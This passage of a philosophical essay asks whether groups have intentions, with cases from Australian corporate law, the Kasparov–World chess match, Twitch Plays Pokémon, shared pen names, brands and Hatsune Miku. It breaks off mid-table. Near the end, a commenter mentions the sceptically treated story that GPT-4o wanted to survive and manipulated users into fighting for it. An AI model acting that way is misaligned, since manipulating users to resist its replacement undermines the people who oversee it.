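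However, a tolerant culture seems to be weaker evidence of intention than a decision. A firm might tolerate late safety inspections out of laziness, without trying to achieve anything by the delays. The Code treats such a firm as having authorised the offence. That may be a good rule for controlling companies even if it doesn't accurately describe what the firm was trying to do. Prosecutors have rarely relied on these provisions, so courts have had few chances to say how strong the evidence must be.

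### Intentions in the company's systems

The Australian legal scholar Elise Bant thinks we should look for a company's intentions in how it regularly operates. Her model, Systems Intentionality, holds that companies both have and reveal their states of mind through their systems, policies and practices (Bant 2025, in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*).

She explains this with the example of a cook who follows a cake recipe. We can tell without reading the cook's mind that they mean to bake a cake, and it doesn't matter whether a helper or a food processor beats the eggs. Even a helper who follows the instructions because he wrongly believes they will ruin the cake doesn't change what the cook intends. If the cook claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes, a broken machine or a saboteur might be to blame. But if the cook produces pancakes every week and never changes the recipe, we should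 conclude that they want pancakes.

Bant argues that the same reasoning applies to companies. A system that works repeatedly is unlikely to do so by accident, so a company that claims to have made a mistake should have to show how it happened. Its bonuses, default settings, response to complaints and omissions also count as evidence.

The High Court of Australia considered this approach in 2024, in *Productivity Partners v ACCC*. Captain Cook College ran courses under a federal loan scheme. According to the court's summary of *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), which it decided together with the college's appeal, the government paid course fees directly to the college. On a set date for each unit, the student became liable to repay the fees plus a 20 per cent loan charge. Recruiters working on commission sometimes signed up people who were unsuitable for the courses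 or didn't realise they had enrolled.

The college had two controls to protect such people. Bant reports that about half the students withdrew before the college could claim their fees. The college removed both controls for enrolments between 7 September and 18 December 2015, and its earnings rose sharply. Johnson Winter Slattery, an Australian law firm, puts the revenue from unwitting or unsuitable students at about 54 million Australian dollars.

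All seven judges dismissed the appeals, upholding the finding that the college had acted unconscionably, in breach of consumer law. Justice Gordon wrote that companies "think" and act through systems. The college had the controls because it knew what the recruiters might do, and removing those controls showed that it meant to profit at the students' expense. Justice Edelman accepted that the college may not have desired unsuitable enrolments as an end in themselves, but held that it had chosen them as a means of making more money. This distinction matters because there was no evidence that the decision-makers wanted the students to suffer, as the law firm Ashurst points out in *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*.

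The case is an imperfect test of whether a company can have an intention that no individual shares, because the college's acting chief executive, Mr Wills, knew the essential facts and the court held him liable too. An earlier case about a college called Empower is more informative. The regulator didn't allege that any particular officer of Empower knew of any specific misconduct by a recruiter. Justice Gleeson still found that its untrained recruiters, generous commissions and missing safeguards added up to an unconscionable system that showed "callous indifference" to consumer protection, though a company can be indifferent to harm without aiming at it.

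Australian judges also differ about which systems belong to the company. Edelman wrote of systems that senior people have authorised. Bant objects that this could bring back the search for a guilty director, and prefers Gordon's view that a system may simply grow out of practice. Bant and Cheong both count Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning, though Bant is more cautious about the extent of their support. The approach has since spread beyond consumer law: in April 2026 the Supreme Court of Victoria approved it as a way to prove a public body's state of mind in a claim for misfeasance in public office, according to the University of Western Australia's note on *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026).

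### A firm that overcharges its customers

An imaginary broadband firm, Larkfield, rents out routers for £6 a month. Because of a fault in its billing software, 40,000 customers go on paying after they have returned their routers, which brings in £240,000 a month. Three warnings reach different departments:

- A call-centre supervisor tells customer service that many callers say they have sent their routers back. She assumes that most of them are mistaken.
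- An engineer tells the IT department that the stock database has stopped passing on returns. He doesn't know that the billing software relies on it.
- An accountant tells the finance department that rental income looks too high for the number of routers on hire. She expects the figures to even out by the end of the year.

No director or senior manager hears about this. After 14 months and £3.36 million in wrong charges, an auditor happens to read all three reports together. Larkfield fixes the software within a week and refunds everybody.

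Under the test in *Tesco*, Larkfield did not know it was overcharging people, because nobody senior knew any of the facts. If we add up what its employees knew, Larkfield had all the facts it needed to work this out, but nobody had done so. Like the employee-owned company in the discursive dilemma, Larkfield needs a procedure for drawing conclusions from the separate things it accepts, and it had none that connected these three reports. It would be more accurate to say that Larkfield held the information than that it believed it was overcharging.

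Three slow departments probably don't amount to a culture of tolerating wrong charges. Bant would require an explanation from Larkfield because its system produced the same result for 14 months, but the fault and the prompt refunds provide a good one. Cyert and March's theory fits this version well, because each department dealt with its own problem and nobody was responsible for seeing how the problems were connected.

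Now imagine that there is no auditor. Larkfield's call-centre script tells staff to refund anyone who complains and close the case, without reporting the fault. Only 2,000 of the 40,000 customers complain, so Larkfield keeps £228,000 a month. In another version, the software used to run a nightly check that caught wrong charges, and the operations director switched it off because it was reducing income. The tests would probably give these results:

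| Test | Auditor finds the fault | Refunds only on request | Director removes the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing individual | No knowledge | No knowledge | Intention, if the director is senior enough |
| Pooled knowledge | Knows the facts; no intention | Knows the facts; perhaps wilful indifference | Knows the facts; intention from the director |
| Corporate culture | Probably no authorisation | Probably tolerated | Authorised |
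| Company's systems | Mistake | Keeping the money looks intended | Overcharging is a means to profit |

The version in which Larkfield refunds only those who complain is the hardest to judge. Whoever wrote the script may have wanted only to keep calls short, and the software wasn't supposed to charge for returned routers. Bant's presumption that a system does what its owner intends is less convincing here, because complicated software often repeats an error that nobody understands. But a company that refunds the same wrong charge every week has good reason to look for the cause. Bant discusses a real scheme with a similar history. In 2016, the Australian government introduced Robodebt, an automated system for recovering welfare debts. When reports of harm emerged, the government went from saying the scheme was meant to protect the welfare system to blaming administrative error, but it kept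 the scheme running until 2020.

How Larkfield deals with errors that cost it money would be useful evidence. Suppose another fault had let 40,000 customers keep their routers without paying for them. If Larkfield also took more than a year to notice that fault, its departments are probably just bad at sharing information. If it found the fault within a month, because a weekly report flags any fall in income but nothing flags an unexplained rise, its procedures correct errors only when those errors reduce its income. That would be good evidence that Larkfield's goal is to protect its income and that accurate bills matter to it only as a means, even if no employee ever decided to overcharge anyone.

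## Crowds that play or speak as one

An online crowd may have only a page for voting, without the staff, records and internal decision structure that a company usually has. People still describe such crowds as bold or stubborn, especially when all the members control the same chess pieces or video-game character, or sign the same name.

### The World against Kasparov

On 21 June 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to vote. He moved every 48 hours, and his opponents, known as the World Team, had 24 hours to reply. Under the rules Microsoft announced in *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999), people could vote for a move of their own or one suggested by any of four advisers, who were strong players aged between 14 and 19. The team played whichever move got the most votes,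 even without a majority.

Microsoft (1999) counted more than 58,000 voters over the four months. Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) reports that between 6,000 and 10,000 people voted on a typical turn, but *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) gives a figure of about 5,000. Kasparov won on 22 October, when 51 per cent of the voters chose to resign at move 62. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

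"The World played well" could be a claim about all the voters or only some of the people involved. Marko and Haworth, who both took part, report that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the advisers' suggestions. The rest gathered on a forum, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts. One of the advisers, the 15-year-old American champion Irina Krush, collected the forum's findings and presented them to the voters with detailed arguments. From move 10 to move 50, the World played her recommendation every time.

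Many of Krush's recommendations came from other people, which is a reason to doubt that Kasparov was really playing her and that the World Team was a puppet. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman proposed the 15th move, and the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman the 18th. Krush also had to persuade the voters, sometimes against all three of the other advisers. At move 26 her choice won by 42.61 per cent to 42.14, a margin of about 24 votes if 5,000 people voted.

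### Did the World Team have a plan?

A run of good moves is weaker evidence of a plan in chess than it would be in business, because the position on the board contains nearly everything a player needs to know. If Microsoft had recruited a new set of strong players for every move and hidden the earlier discussions from them, they could still have played well by finding a good reply to each position. Moves 11 to 14 are even weaker evidence, because the World had hardly any choice about them.

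Looking for preparation is more informative, and the 10th move is a good place to start. Krush and Regan explain in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999) that Krush had been studying a new queen move for over a week before Kasparov gave the World the chance to play it. She introduced it on the forum and told another adviser that she would recommend it. The queen attacked two pawns at once, and in the exchanges that followed the World gave up a rook for a knight and two pawns. This was certainly planned, but mostly by Krush and her trainers, and the voters only had to be persuaded once.

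The forum's preparations for the end of the game are better evidence of a shared plan. The World Team asked for a computer-generated table of perfect play with a king and two queens on each side, as Nalimov, Wirth and Haworth (1999), in *KQQKQQ and the Kasparov-World Game*, report. There was no reason to ask for this unless people were thinking about positions that might arise many moves later. At move 47, the analyst Ken Regan wrote a guide for the other players, *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, which set out four ways to defend:

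- keep the queen active and the king in a safe corner,
- push the World's own pawns forward as fast as possible,
- delay the advance of Kasparov's last pawn, or
- send the king up the board behind one of the pawns.

Most of the analysts favoured pushing the World's pawns, probably while delaying Kasparov's. The guide even recommended pushing a pawn to a square where Kasparov could capture it, because the pawns were in the way of the World's queen.

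We can compare this guide with the World's moves. At move 51, Kasparov attacked a pawn. The forum preferred to ignore this and move the king into the corner, but the voters narrowly chose to push the pawn to safety. At move 54 they pushed it again, to a square where Kasparov took it. These two moves would contradict each other if the World's goal had been to keep the pawn, but they make sense together if the goal was to free the queen.

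But this doesn't show that the voters had that goal. Many of them may have pushed the pawn at move 51 simply to save it, and then followed Krush's advice to sacrifice it. Most of them had never visited the forum. The plan is much easier to find on the forum, where people wrote it down in advance, than in the votes.

The sacrifice was a mistake. According to Marko and Haworth, a different queen move would have held the draw, and the World was theoretically lost from then on. The forum could still have had a plan, because a plan can rest on a false belief, as when the bin robot tried to pick up a shadow.

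Kasparov said after the game that he had been reading the forum and using it to his advantage. This would have helped him much less if the discussions there had been a poor guide to how the World would play.

The forum, together with Krush, therefore seems a better candidate for agency than the whole body of voters. It kept records, pursued a draw for weeks and revised its analysis after each of Kasparov's surprises, so it was more adaptable than the bathers who formed a single human chain. But it existed for only one game and couldn't make the voters do anything, so "quasi-agential" is probably the right description. The voters had an aggregate preference on each turn, which often matched the forum's because Krush was persuasive.

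### The disputed votes

Even "the World chose this move" is true only if the votes were genuine. After move 51, someone claimed to have rigged the result by voting many times. Microsoft replied that this was impossible. Martin Sims, a member of the forum, then cast enough votes by himself to give 5 per cent of the total to an absurd move that gave away the queen.

The winning margin at move 51 was also about five points, 39 per cent to 34, so one person using Sims's method could have decided it. Nobody has proved that this happened, and Microsoft later maintained that false votes made a significant difference only at move 59. But if it did happen, "the World chose to push the pawn" would be false even as a summary of what the voters wanted.

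At move 58, problems with email kept Krush's recommendation off the site. The voters chose, by 49 per cent to 44, a move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. Another adviser had recommended the same move as Krush, but without her arguments it didn't win enough votes. A lasting group agent has to cope with losing a member, which the World Team couldn't do even for a day. Microsoft had made coping harder by asking the advisers, after their success at move 10, to stop coordinating their recommendations.

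On the next move, the World voted to give away its queen. No one could have predicted this by assuming that the World Team wanted a draw. It is easy to understand as the choice of individuals who were angry about the missing recommendation, knew the game was lost and had no option to resign. Salon suggested that a few disgruntled players might have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft cancelled the vote, including the legitimate votes, and itself chose a sensible 59th move for the World Team.

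### A million people with one controller

The World Team had a day to think about each move, but the players of *Twitch Plays Pokémon* had only a few seconds. In February 2014, an anonymous Australian programmer set up a copy of the video game *Pokémon Red* on Twitch, a live video site. Anyone watching could type the name of a button, such as "left", into the chat, and the one character they all controlled would respond. The crowd finished the game on 1 March, after more than 16 days. About 1.16 million people took part, up to 121,000 of them at once.

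At first the software carried out every command in order, a mode players called "anarchy". After the crowd had been stuck in a maze for most of a day, the programmer added a second mode, "democracy", in which people voted for a few seconds and the software carried out only the most popular command. Players could also vote to switch between the modes.

Finishing *Pokémon Red* is weak evidence that a crowd shared a goal, because the game is very forgiving. The player collects creatures and trains them to fight. If they all lose, the character returns to a safe place with less money, but the creatures keep the strength they have gained. Even random button presses would therefore win some fights and make the creatures stronger over time. In chess against Kasparov, random moves would almost immediately lead to a losing position that no later move could repair.

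A long, precise route is a better test. Suppose the character has to walk to the right along a ledge, and a single press of "down" drops it off and sends it back to the start. For simplicity, the only buttons are "right" and "down", and somebody presses one of them every second. The table compares random presses with a crowd in which seven out of eight presses are "right". In the last column, the same crowd votes every ten seconds, and "right" always wins.

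| Length of ledge | Random presses | Crowd, every command carried out | Crowd, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 squares | 34 minutes | 22 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 20 squares | 24 days | 1 minute 48 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 40 squares | 70,000 years | 28 minutes | 6 minutes 40 seconds |

The figures for the first two methods are average times. Getting past the shortest ledge takes 10 "rights" in a row, which random pressing produces after 2,046 presses on average, and each extra square roughly doubles that number. Getting past a long ledge in an afternoon would therefore be strong evidence that most players were trying to go the same way, and getting past a short one would be much weaker evidence. The real crowd had a harder task because the video was delayed, so players often reacted to a position the character had already left.

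The table also shows that voting helps the crowd on a long ledge by filtering out the minority who would ruin the attempt with a single press. Voting only slows the crowd down on a short ledge, where an occasional wrong press does little harm. This fits the history, because the programmer introduced voting when the crowd got stuck at a spot that required precise movements.

However, the crowd doesn't have an intention of its own just because most players want to go right. The game had already given each player the same goal, so they didn't need to form one as a group. Voting on the next button doesn't give the crowd a plan either. Suppose 55 per cent want to visit a shop on the left and 45 per cent want to fight an opponent on the right. The character sets off for the shop, but if some of the majority then go to bed and supporters of the fight log on, it turns around halfway. Each vote fairly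 reflects what people want at that moment, but nothing commits the next voters to finishing the trip. Players did post maps and agree on targets elsewhere online, and those discussions are more likely to contain a plan.

The fans also attributed beliefs to the character. The crowd kept opening the item list by accident and selecting a fossil that was useless at the time, and fans joked that the character was consulting it as a god. This as-if attribution, like the lectern's wish to stay where it is, was invented to fit behaviour that people had already seen, and stray button presses explain that behaviour just as well.

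### Texts with one signature

A crowd can also share a name. In the 1930s, a group of young French mathematicians began writing textbooks as Nicolas Bourbaki. Bourbaki is a persona, a named character presented as the source of words or acts that other people produce. No such man existed, so the possible agent is the group that wrote the books.

One member would draft a chapter, and somebody would read it aloud at a meeting while the others criticized it line by line. Another member would then write a new version, and the process would repeat, often for years. The group published nothing until everyone agreed. Requiring unanimity avoids the discursive dilemma but is slow. Ana, Ben and Carla could hardly have run their company this way, but the mathematicians had plenty of time and could often settle a disagreement with a proof.

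The group's members invited new ones, and everyone was expected to leave at 50. The founders are long gone, but the group has continued the series, which now runs to 29 books in French. When it finds an error or a better approach, it can replace a book with a revised edition.

Bourbaki's earlier volumes limit what the group can sensibly do next. By the 1950s, some members wanted to rebuild the work on category theory, a newer general framework for mathematics. The group kept to its old approach partly because the published volumes rested on different foundations and rewriting them would have been a huge task. We can explain this choice better by knowing what Bourbaki had already published than by knowing only which theory its members liked best at the time, and this is a good sign that Bourbaki is a group agent.

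In 1994, activists in Bologna borrowed the name of Luther Blissett, an English footballer, and invited anyone to use it. Hundreds of artists and activists across Europe did so, for pranks, performances and political writing. If one of them published a manifesto as Luther Blissett and another denounced it the next day under the same name, the second statement wouldn't correct the first, because both authors would have an equal right to the name. So there would be no answer to what Luther Blissett thought of the manifesto, although each author would have an opinion.

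Some of the people using the name did form smaller, organised groups. Four Italians wrote the historical novel *Q* together and published it as Luther Blissett in 1999. At the end of that year, the Italian founders announced that they were giving up the name in a symbolic suicide, but they couldn't stop anybody else from using it. In January 2000 the four writers founded a collective called Wu Ming, a name that refers only to its own members. "Wu Ming has withdrawn its statement" can therefore be true in a way that "Luther Blissett has withdrawn his statement" can't, even though some of the same people were involved. The difference comes from a change in the rule about who could speak, not from any increase in the group's intelligence or unity.

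Anonymous, a name that internet activists and hackers have used since the 2000s, is similarly open. When someone broke into Sony's PlayStation Network in April 2011, a statement from AnonOps, a chat network that activists used to organise attacks, denied involvement but said that other people in Anonymous might have acted on their own. Sony later reported finding a file named "Anonymous" on one of its servers. Anyone could have written the statement or the file, so neither could settle whether Anonymous was responsible. We can still ask whether the organisers of AnonOps planned the attack, since they were identifiable people with a place to make decisions. Claims about what Anonymous wants are usually safest as summaries of what many participants say, and a claim about a particular operation should name the smaller group behind it.

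### How a crowd could become more like an agent

Marko and Haworth suggested that any future match like Kasparov's should have a permanent, searchable forum, an agreed way to manage the team's analysis, and votes on where to concentrate its efforts. They also criticised the lack of published rules, the weak voting system and the missing link between the forum and the voters. They were trying to help a crowd play better chess, but most of these changes would also have made the crowd more like an agent.

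A searchable forum would give the team a memory that didn't depend on which members were awake, but two halves of the team could still use it to pursue opposite plans. The team would also need a procedure for settling conflicts over plans as well as single moves. For example, it might vote at move 47 on which of Regan's four defences to adopt, and require a second vote to abandon it. A newcomer at move 51 would then have a reason to support the chosen defence even if she would have preferred another. Voting on each move separately gives her no such reason, and if the voters' rankings form a Condorcet cycle, the result may depend only on which options are listed.

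Finally, the team would need control over who acts in its name. This includes stopping people from voting twice and preventing an organiser from replacing the team's move with their own. Control achieves little without the other features, because ten people who share an account's password can keep everyone else out and still contradict each other every day.

Luther Blissett's founders could have kept an archive of approved statements, held a vote on anything controversial, and publicly disowned everybody else who used the name. We could then have asked what Luther Blissett believed and expected an answer. But the founders had chosen the name so that anyone could be Luther Blissett, and they would have had to give that up.

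## Brands and characters made by fans

Nobody owned the name Luther Blissett, but companies own most famous personas. If someone says that a brand cares about its customers, or that a virtual singer is shy, the agent could be any of at least three things: the persona, the organisation that owns it, or the people who write its words or draw its face.

Suppose a brand of jam called Aunt Hettie's has a persona, Aunt Hettie, who appears on the label as a smiling old woman. A food company owns the brand and decides what goes into the jars. A copywriter at an advertising agency wrote the slogan "I only want the best for your family". The company may want to sell more jam, and the copywriter may want to finish work for the day, so we can't conclude from the slogan that anyone wants the best for your family.

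### How people judge a brand's intentions

People still find it easy to say what a brand intends. Kervyn, Fiske and Malone (2012), in *Brands as intentional agents framework*, tried to explain how they do it. They adapted the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology about how people judge social groups. On this model, we want to know two things about anyone we meet: what they intend towards us, and whether they can carry it out. The researchers expected people to judge brands in the same way, and the combination of answers to produce one of four emotions:

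- admiration for brands that seem well-intentioned and able,
- pity for brands that seem well-intentioned but unable,
- envy of brands that seem able but ill-intentioned, and
- contempt for brands that seem neither well-intentioned nor able.

Their first study was an experiment with an invented brand, "Brand A". American adults, recruited online, read that people largely saw the brand as either having or lacking good intentions towards ordinary people, and as either skilled or unskilled at achieving its goals. They then rated how warm and competent the brand was, how strongly they felt each emotion towards it, and how likely they were to buy from it and stay loyal.

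The results supported 12 of the researchers' 14 predictions. Good intentions and high ability each increased admiration, interest in buying and loyalty, and reduced contempt. High ability also increased envy and reduced pity. The two failed predictions were that participants would pity the well-intentioned brand more than the ill-intentioned one, and that they would envy the ill-intentioned one more.

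The second study was a survey about 16 real names, four for each combination. American adults rated how well statements such as "Has good intentions toward ordinary people" described each of them. The table compares the ratings with the average for all 16.

| Brands | Perceived intentions | Perceived ability | Emotion above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey's, Johnson & Johnson, Campbell's, Coca-Cola | High | High | Admiration |
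| US Postal Service, veterans' hospitals, Amtrak, public transportation | High | Low | Pity, except for Amtrak |
| Rolex, Porsche, Rolls-Royce, Mercedes | Low, but average for Mercedes | High, but average for Rolls-Royce | Envy |
| BP, AIG, Goldman Sachs, Marlboro | Low | Low or average | Contempt |

Perceived intentions and perceived ability each helped predict whether people would buy from a brand and feel loyal to it. As in the experiment, perceived intentions didn't predict pity or envy. In *Social perception of brands*, the same researchers (Kervyn de Meerendré, Fiske and Malone, 2022) review a decade of further work and report that later studies have generally confirmed that intentions matter most to people. So the framework seems useful for understanding customers, at least in the judgment of the people who proposed it.

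### Why the ratings don't reveal what a brand wants

Participants could rate Brand A's warmth and say whether they admired it, even though it had no owner, staff or products. People can therefore give confident answers about a brand's intentions even when nothing exists that could have those intentions.

The real names in the survey have the same problem, though less obviously. Goldman Sachs is a firm with directors and policies, so it might have intentions. Marlboro is a name on cigarette packets, and the company that sells them is a separate candidate for having intentions. "Public transportation" covers many bus and train services with no common management. The survey produced an intentions score for each of them. A low score is also ambiguous, because people could disagree that Rolex has good intentions either because they think it means ordinary people harm or because they think a watch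 brand has no attitude toward people.

Kervyn and colleagues describe an experiment in which perceived intentions changed although the company's conduct didn't. Jennifer Aaker, Kathleen Vohs and Cassie Mogilner showed people a web page advertising a bag. Some saw an address ending in ".com", and others saw one ending in ".org", which is typical of non-profit organisations. Those who saw ".org" thought the company was warmer and less competent.

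A company can also manage two images at once. Toyota had a reputation for affordable, dependable cars when it created Lexus for richer buyers. Under the framework, people should see Toyota as well-intentioned towards the general public and Lexus as less so. But keeping the two images apart was a single plan made by Toyota.

In *On Brand Stereotyping*, the marketing scholar Georgios Halkias (2022) criticises researchers for applying stereotype theory to brands without asking whether it fits. He argues that a stereotype is a belief about a category, which people then apply to its members. If he is right, someone's low rating of Rolex may mostly reflect what they think of luxury goods. He also infers from how attached people become to brands that brands have a form of humanlike agency. This seems right only in the sense that people treat brands as if they had agency, because people's attachment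 to a brand is evidence about the people. *Tasteful Brands*, which uses the framework to study how food tastes to consumers, is more careful. It treats the framework as a model of how consumers think about brands, not of how brands objectively differ.

To find out what a brand intends, we need to look at who controls it. Suppose the food company sells Aunt Hettie's to a rival, which keeps the label but replaces half the fruit with sugar. Customers might rate Aunt Hettie's intentions as highly as before until they tasted the jam. Anyone who knew the new owner's plans could have predicted the change, but the smiling character on the label gave no sign of it.

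The new owner might instead keep the expensive fruit because customers expect it of Aunt Hettie. Her image would then affect what goes into the jars, but only through the owner's beliefs about its customers, and the owner would still be the one making the decision.

### A singer with hardly any biography

Hatsune Miku is a harder case than Aunt Hettie because thousands of people outside the company that owns her have helped shape her. Crypton Future Media, a Japanese music software company, released her on 31 August 2007 as a program for making songs. The user types in a melody and lyrics, and the program joins small pieces of sound recorded by the voice actress Saki Fujita. The box showed a girl with very long turquoise pigtails. In *Hatsune Miku and the Double Nature of Voice Library Software*, Hernández Hernández (2020) reports that the program sold more than 40,000 copies in a year. Earlier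 software of the same kind had been a success with 3,000 copies sold in its first year.

The official profile in Crypton's *Who is Hatsune Miku?* gives her age as 16, height as 158 cm and weight as 42 kg, along with her favourite genres, tempos and vocal range. Crypton deliberately gave her no personality. When Al-Jamie asked why, in *Hatsune Miku*, the company answered that this let users be creative. Its head, Hiroyuki Itō, calls the character an interface, which is useful only if anybody can use it.

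Crypton originally prohibited any unofficial use of the character, as Loo (2008) reports in *Virtual Gackt Software Maker to Allow Derivative Works*. In December 2007 it published guidelines that allowed fans to make their own works, and in 2009 it replaced individual permissions with a general licence. Fans could use the character if they didn't make a profit, offend public morality or infringe anyone else's rights. In 2012 Crypton also released the original illustrations under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use, which Creative Commons celebrated in *Hatsune Miku joins the CC community*.

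Crypton's rules divide control between the company and the fans. Crypton owns the name and the image and decides on commercial uses case by case. As it explains in *For Creators*, the public licence doesn't cover music, videos or pictures by other people, who keep the copyright in their work.

Fans have written nearly all of Hatsune Miku's more than 100,000 songs. *Still Be Here* (Halo and Matsutoya, 2017), by two artists who staged a performance with the character, describes the variety of fans' versions. There are models of Miku as a baby, a mother, a policewoman and a man, and a German mathematics teacher in his sixties dresses up as a Miku with jet packs and built-in weapons. Fans sometimes make their work consistent with other people's, but they don't have to.

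The people who create with the character don't form a group agent either. Many of them use Piapro, Crypton's website for sharing songs and pictures that others can build on. Users describe this as collaboration, but Hernández Hernández points out that they usually have no commitment to each other and often don't communicate. An illustrator may learn that her drawing is in someone's video only when she sees the video. Sharing work in this way isn't even joint action, although a songwriter and an animator who plan a video together do act jointly.

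### What would count as Miku changing her mind?

In the song "The Disappearance of Hatsune Miku", Miku wants someone to delete her, while in other early songs she longs to reach number one. If a person said both things, we could ask whether she had changed her mind, was torn or had been lying. These questions don't apply to Miku if the songs have different writers, just as they didn't apply to two authors who both signed as Luther Blissett. If one of the songwriters wrote a sequel in which she was glad to be alive, it would continue that writer's story, and another writer could still have her deleted in a later song.

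Miku could change her mind only if an earlier attitude counted as hers in every song and a later one replaced it in a way that songwriters had reason to respect. Crypton does meet this condition. After receiving more requests than a small company could answer, it replaced its policy against unofficial works with a different one and kept to it.

Halo and Matsutoya think Miku gained some autonomy when songwriters stopped writing about the troubles of a virtual singer. They date the change to "Melt", a song about a shy girl who cuts her fringe so that a boy will notice. The credits also changed, with the earliest songs on iTunes naming only Miku, later ones naming the songwriter "featuring" Miku, and eventually many naming only the songwriter. This gave songwriters more freedom, but it weakens the case for Miku's own agency. Once the lyrics openly expressed what the songwriters wanted to say,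 there was less reason to read them as reports of what she felt.

Miku cannot easily correct an error either. In March 2019, after the creator of the video game *Minecraft* made transphobic comments, a parody Twitter account in Miku's name announced that she had created the game. Fanlore's *Hatsune Miku*, a fan-written reference page, describes how the joke spread and how people later credited her with *Harry Potter* for a similar reason. In June 2020, the parody account responded with a drawing that rebuked the people doing this. Whoever ran the account had no more authority over the character than any other fan, so everyone else could carry on with the joke, even though the drawing looks a little like Miku correcting the error.

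Crypton can correct some errors involving Miku. If a fan site gives her height as 168 cm, the company can point to its profile of her, and if the program mispronounces a syllable, Crypton's engineers can fix it in the next version. The first error was the fan's and the second was a software fault, so neither was a false belief held by Miku.

Hatsune Miku can't refuse a song, because the program will process whatever the user types in, though it produces some songs badly. Wataru Sasaki, who developed it at Crypton, told Yamana (2018), in *What does Hatsune Miku embody?*, that the voice is good on high notes, unpleasant when too low, and poor at conveying the full emotional force of a human singer. We can predict all this from how the program works, without supposing that she dislikes any songs, just as we can predict that a violin won't play below its lowest string.

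Other people can refuse on Miku's behalf. Crypton could turn down a tobacco company that wanted her in an advertisement, and LINE, a messaging service, tells people who design Miku stickers to keep to her official appearance. Some fans also objected that Halo and Matsutoya's performance was unfaithful to her, while others defended the idea of a Miku who keeps changing. Nobody could have settled whether Miku would have agreed to the performance, although Crypton could have settled whether it was legal.

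"Miku refused the song" could be true if fans adopted the kind of rules that Luther Blissett's founders could have adopted, and elected a council to apply them. The agent would then be the council, using Miku as a pen name.

### Make-believe or something people have made?

Philosophers of fiction offer two ways to understand what we say about Miku without treating her as an agent. Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) compares fiction to children's games. Suppose some children agree that every tree stump in a wood is a bear. The stumps become props. If there is a stump behind a bush, the agreement makes it true in the game that a bear is there, even if no child has noticed the stump yet.

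On this view, a song about Miku is a prop. Someone who listens to "The Disappearance of Hatsune Miku" and plays along imagines a singer who wants someone to delete her. It is true in that game that she wants this, but false in the game that goes with another song. The two games don't contradict each other, just as two groups of children don't if one group pretends the stumps are bears and the other pretends they are wolves. The view also explains how fans can be right or wrong about her. Most of the games share her profile as a prop, so a fan who says she is 30 is wrong about those games, unless he is starting a new one.

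Walton denies that there are any fictional characters, so on his view Miku does not exist. But statements like "Crypton introduced Miku in 2007" seem plainly true and not part of any game of make-believe. Walton has to explain them as shorthand for facts about people and props, or as moves in another, less official game.

Amie Thomasson finds such statements easier to explain. In *Fiction and Metaphysics* (1999), she argues that fictional characters exist as abstract artefacts, like laws and symphonies. An author has to create a character, which then lasts only as long as there are copies or memories of the works about it and people able to understand them. Crypton's staff and the illustrator would therefore have brought Miku into existence, and fans now help to keep her in existence by preserving recordings, pictures and memories of her.

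Thomasson distinguishes what is true of a character from what is true according to a story. According to her profile, Miku is a 16-year-old girl, but on Thomasson's account she is really something a company created in 2007. It can be hard to count such characters. Thomasson thinks that a later author writes about the same character only if he knows of the earlier one and means to use it. The fan who modelled a male Miku presumably meant to use her, but one could also argue that he made a new character out of an old one.

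Thomasson's account seems better for explaining how people talk about Miku's history, and Walton's for explaining what they do when they enjoy the songs. Miku has no intentions on either account. If she doesn't exist, as Walton holds, she can't want anything. If she exists in the way that a law does, as Thomasson holds, she can affect what people do without wanting anything, just as a law against parking does.

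### An agent spread over many minds

Even if all this is true of the girl in the songs, the agent might be the whole pattern of activity in which fans keep producing new versions of Miku, recruit other fans and defend her against criticism. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit provides a vocabulary for this idea in *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores*.

Kulveit starts from memes, which are ideas, habits, phrases and other bits of culture that spread by copying. A memeplex is a set of memes that help each other spread. Miku's hair, her voice, the best-known songs and the habit of remaking them probably form a memeplex, because someone who finds one is likely to find the others. Some memeplexes build an egregore, much as genes build an animal. An egregore usually runs on many minds at once, and its parts are coordinated well enough that it is useful to treat it as having beliefs and goals.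 Kulveit's example is an ideology that seems to want things and to act through its adherents.

Kulveit extends the idea to chatbots. People share prompts that make a language model adopt a particular character, so an AI persona can spread from one user to another. He uses the term "cyborg egregore" for an egregore that runs partly on human thinking and partly on AI. He also thinks an egregore can help or harm the people who carry it. But spreading and affecting the people who carry it aren't evidence of agency, since a flu virus does both without having intentions.

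Kulveit's definition doesn't settle whether an ideology really is an agent, because treating it as one may be useful even if the attribution is only as-if. He does say that not every memeplex builds an egregore, so the word shouldn't apply to everything that spreads. One commenter under his post warns against seeing optimisation where there isn't any, and gives the example of the story that OpenAI's model GPT-4o wanted to survive and manipulated users into fighting for it. The commenter thinks this could happen but is mostly not what we see. Another points out that we could draw a line around any piece of the world and say that it prefers to do whatever it does, as in Dennett's lectern example.

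### How to tell such an agent from copying

Copying and selection can easily look like a purpose. Suppose that one in ten Miku songs is sad, and that each sad song inspires three new sad songs while each cheerful song inspires two cheerful ones. Among the newest songs, sad ones make up 46 per cent after five rounds and 86 per cent after ten. Every songwriter has only imitated a song they liked, but an observer might naturally say that Miku had turned gloomy or that the fan community was pursuing sadness.

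Miku often carries a leek because of a fan's video. By March 2007, people were posting videos of characters twirling a leek to a Finnish song, the first of them a girl from the cartoon *Bleach*. Five days after Miku's release, a fan named Otomania posted a version with a childlike Miku drawn by another fan. Viewers loved it, and in March 2008 a toy manufacturer sold an official figure of the childlike Miku with a leek, under licence from Crypton. Otomania made a joke, viewers shared it and two companies saw something they could sell, so we can explain every step without supposing that Miku, or anything spread over her fans, wanted a leek.

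To show that a fan-made brand or character is an agent, we need to find things that copying and selection would be unlikely to produce. We also have to rule out the fans' own plans as the explanation, since those can be clever and far-sighted.

| What to watch | Copying and selection | Fans with separate plans | An agent spread over the fans |
|---|---|---|---|
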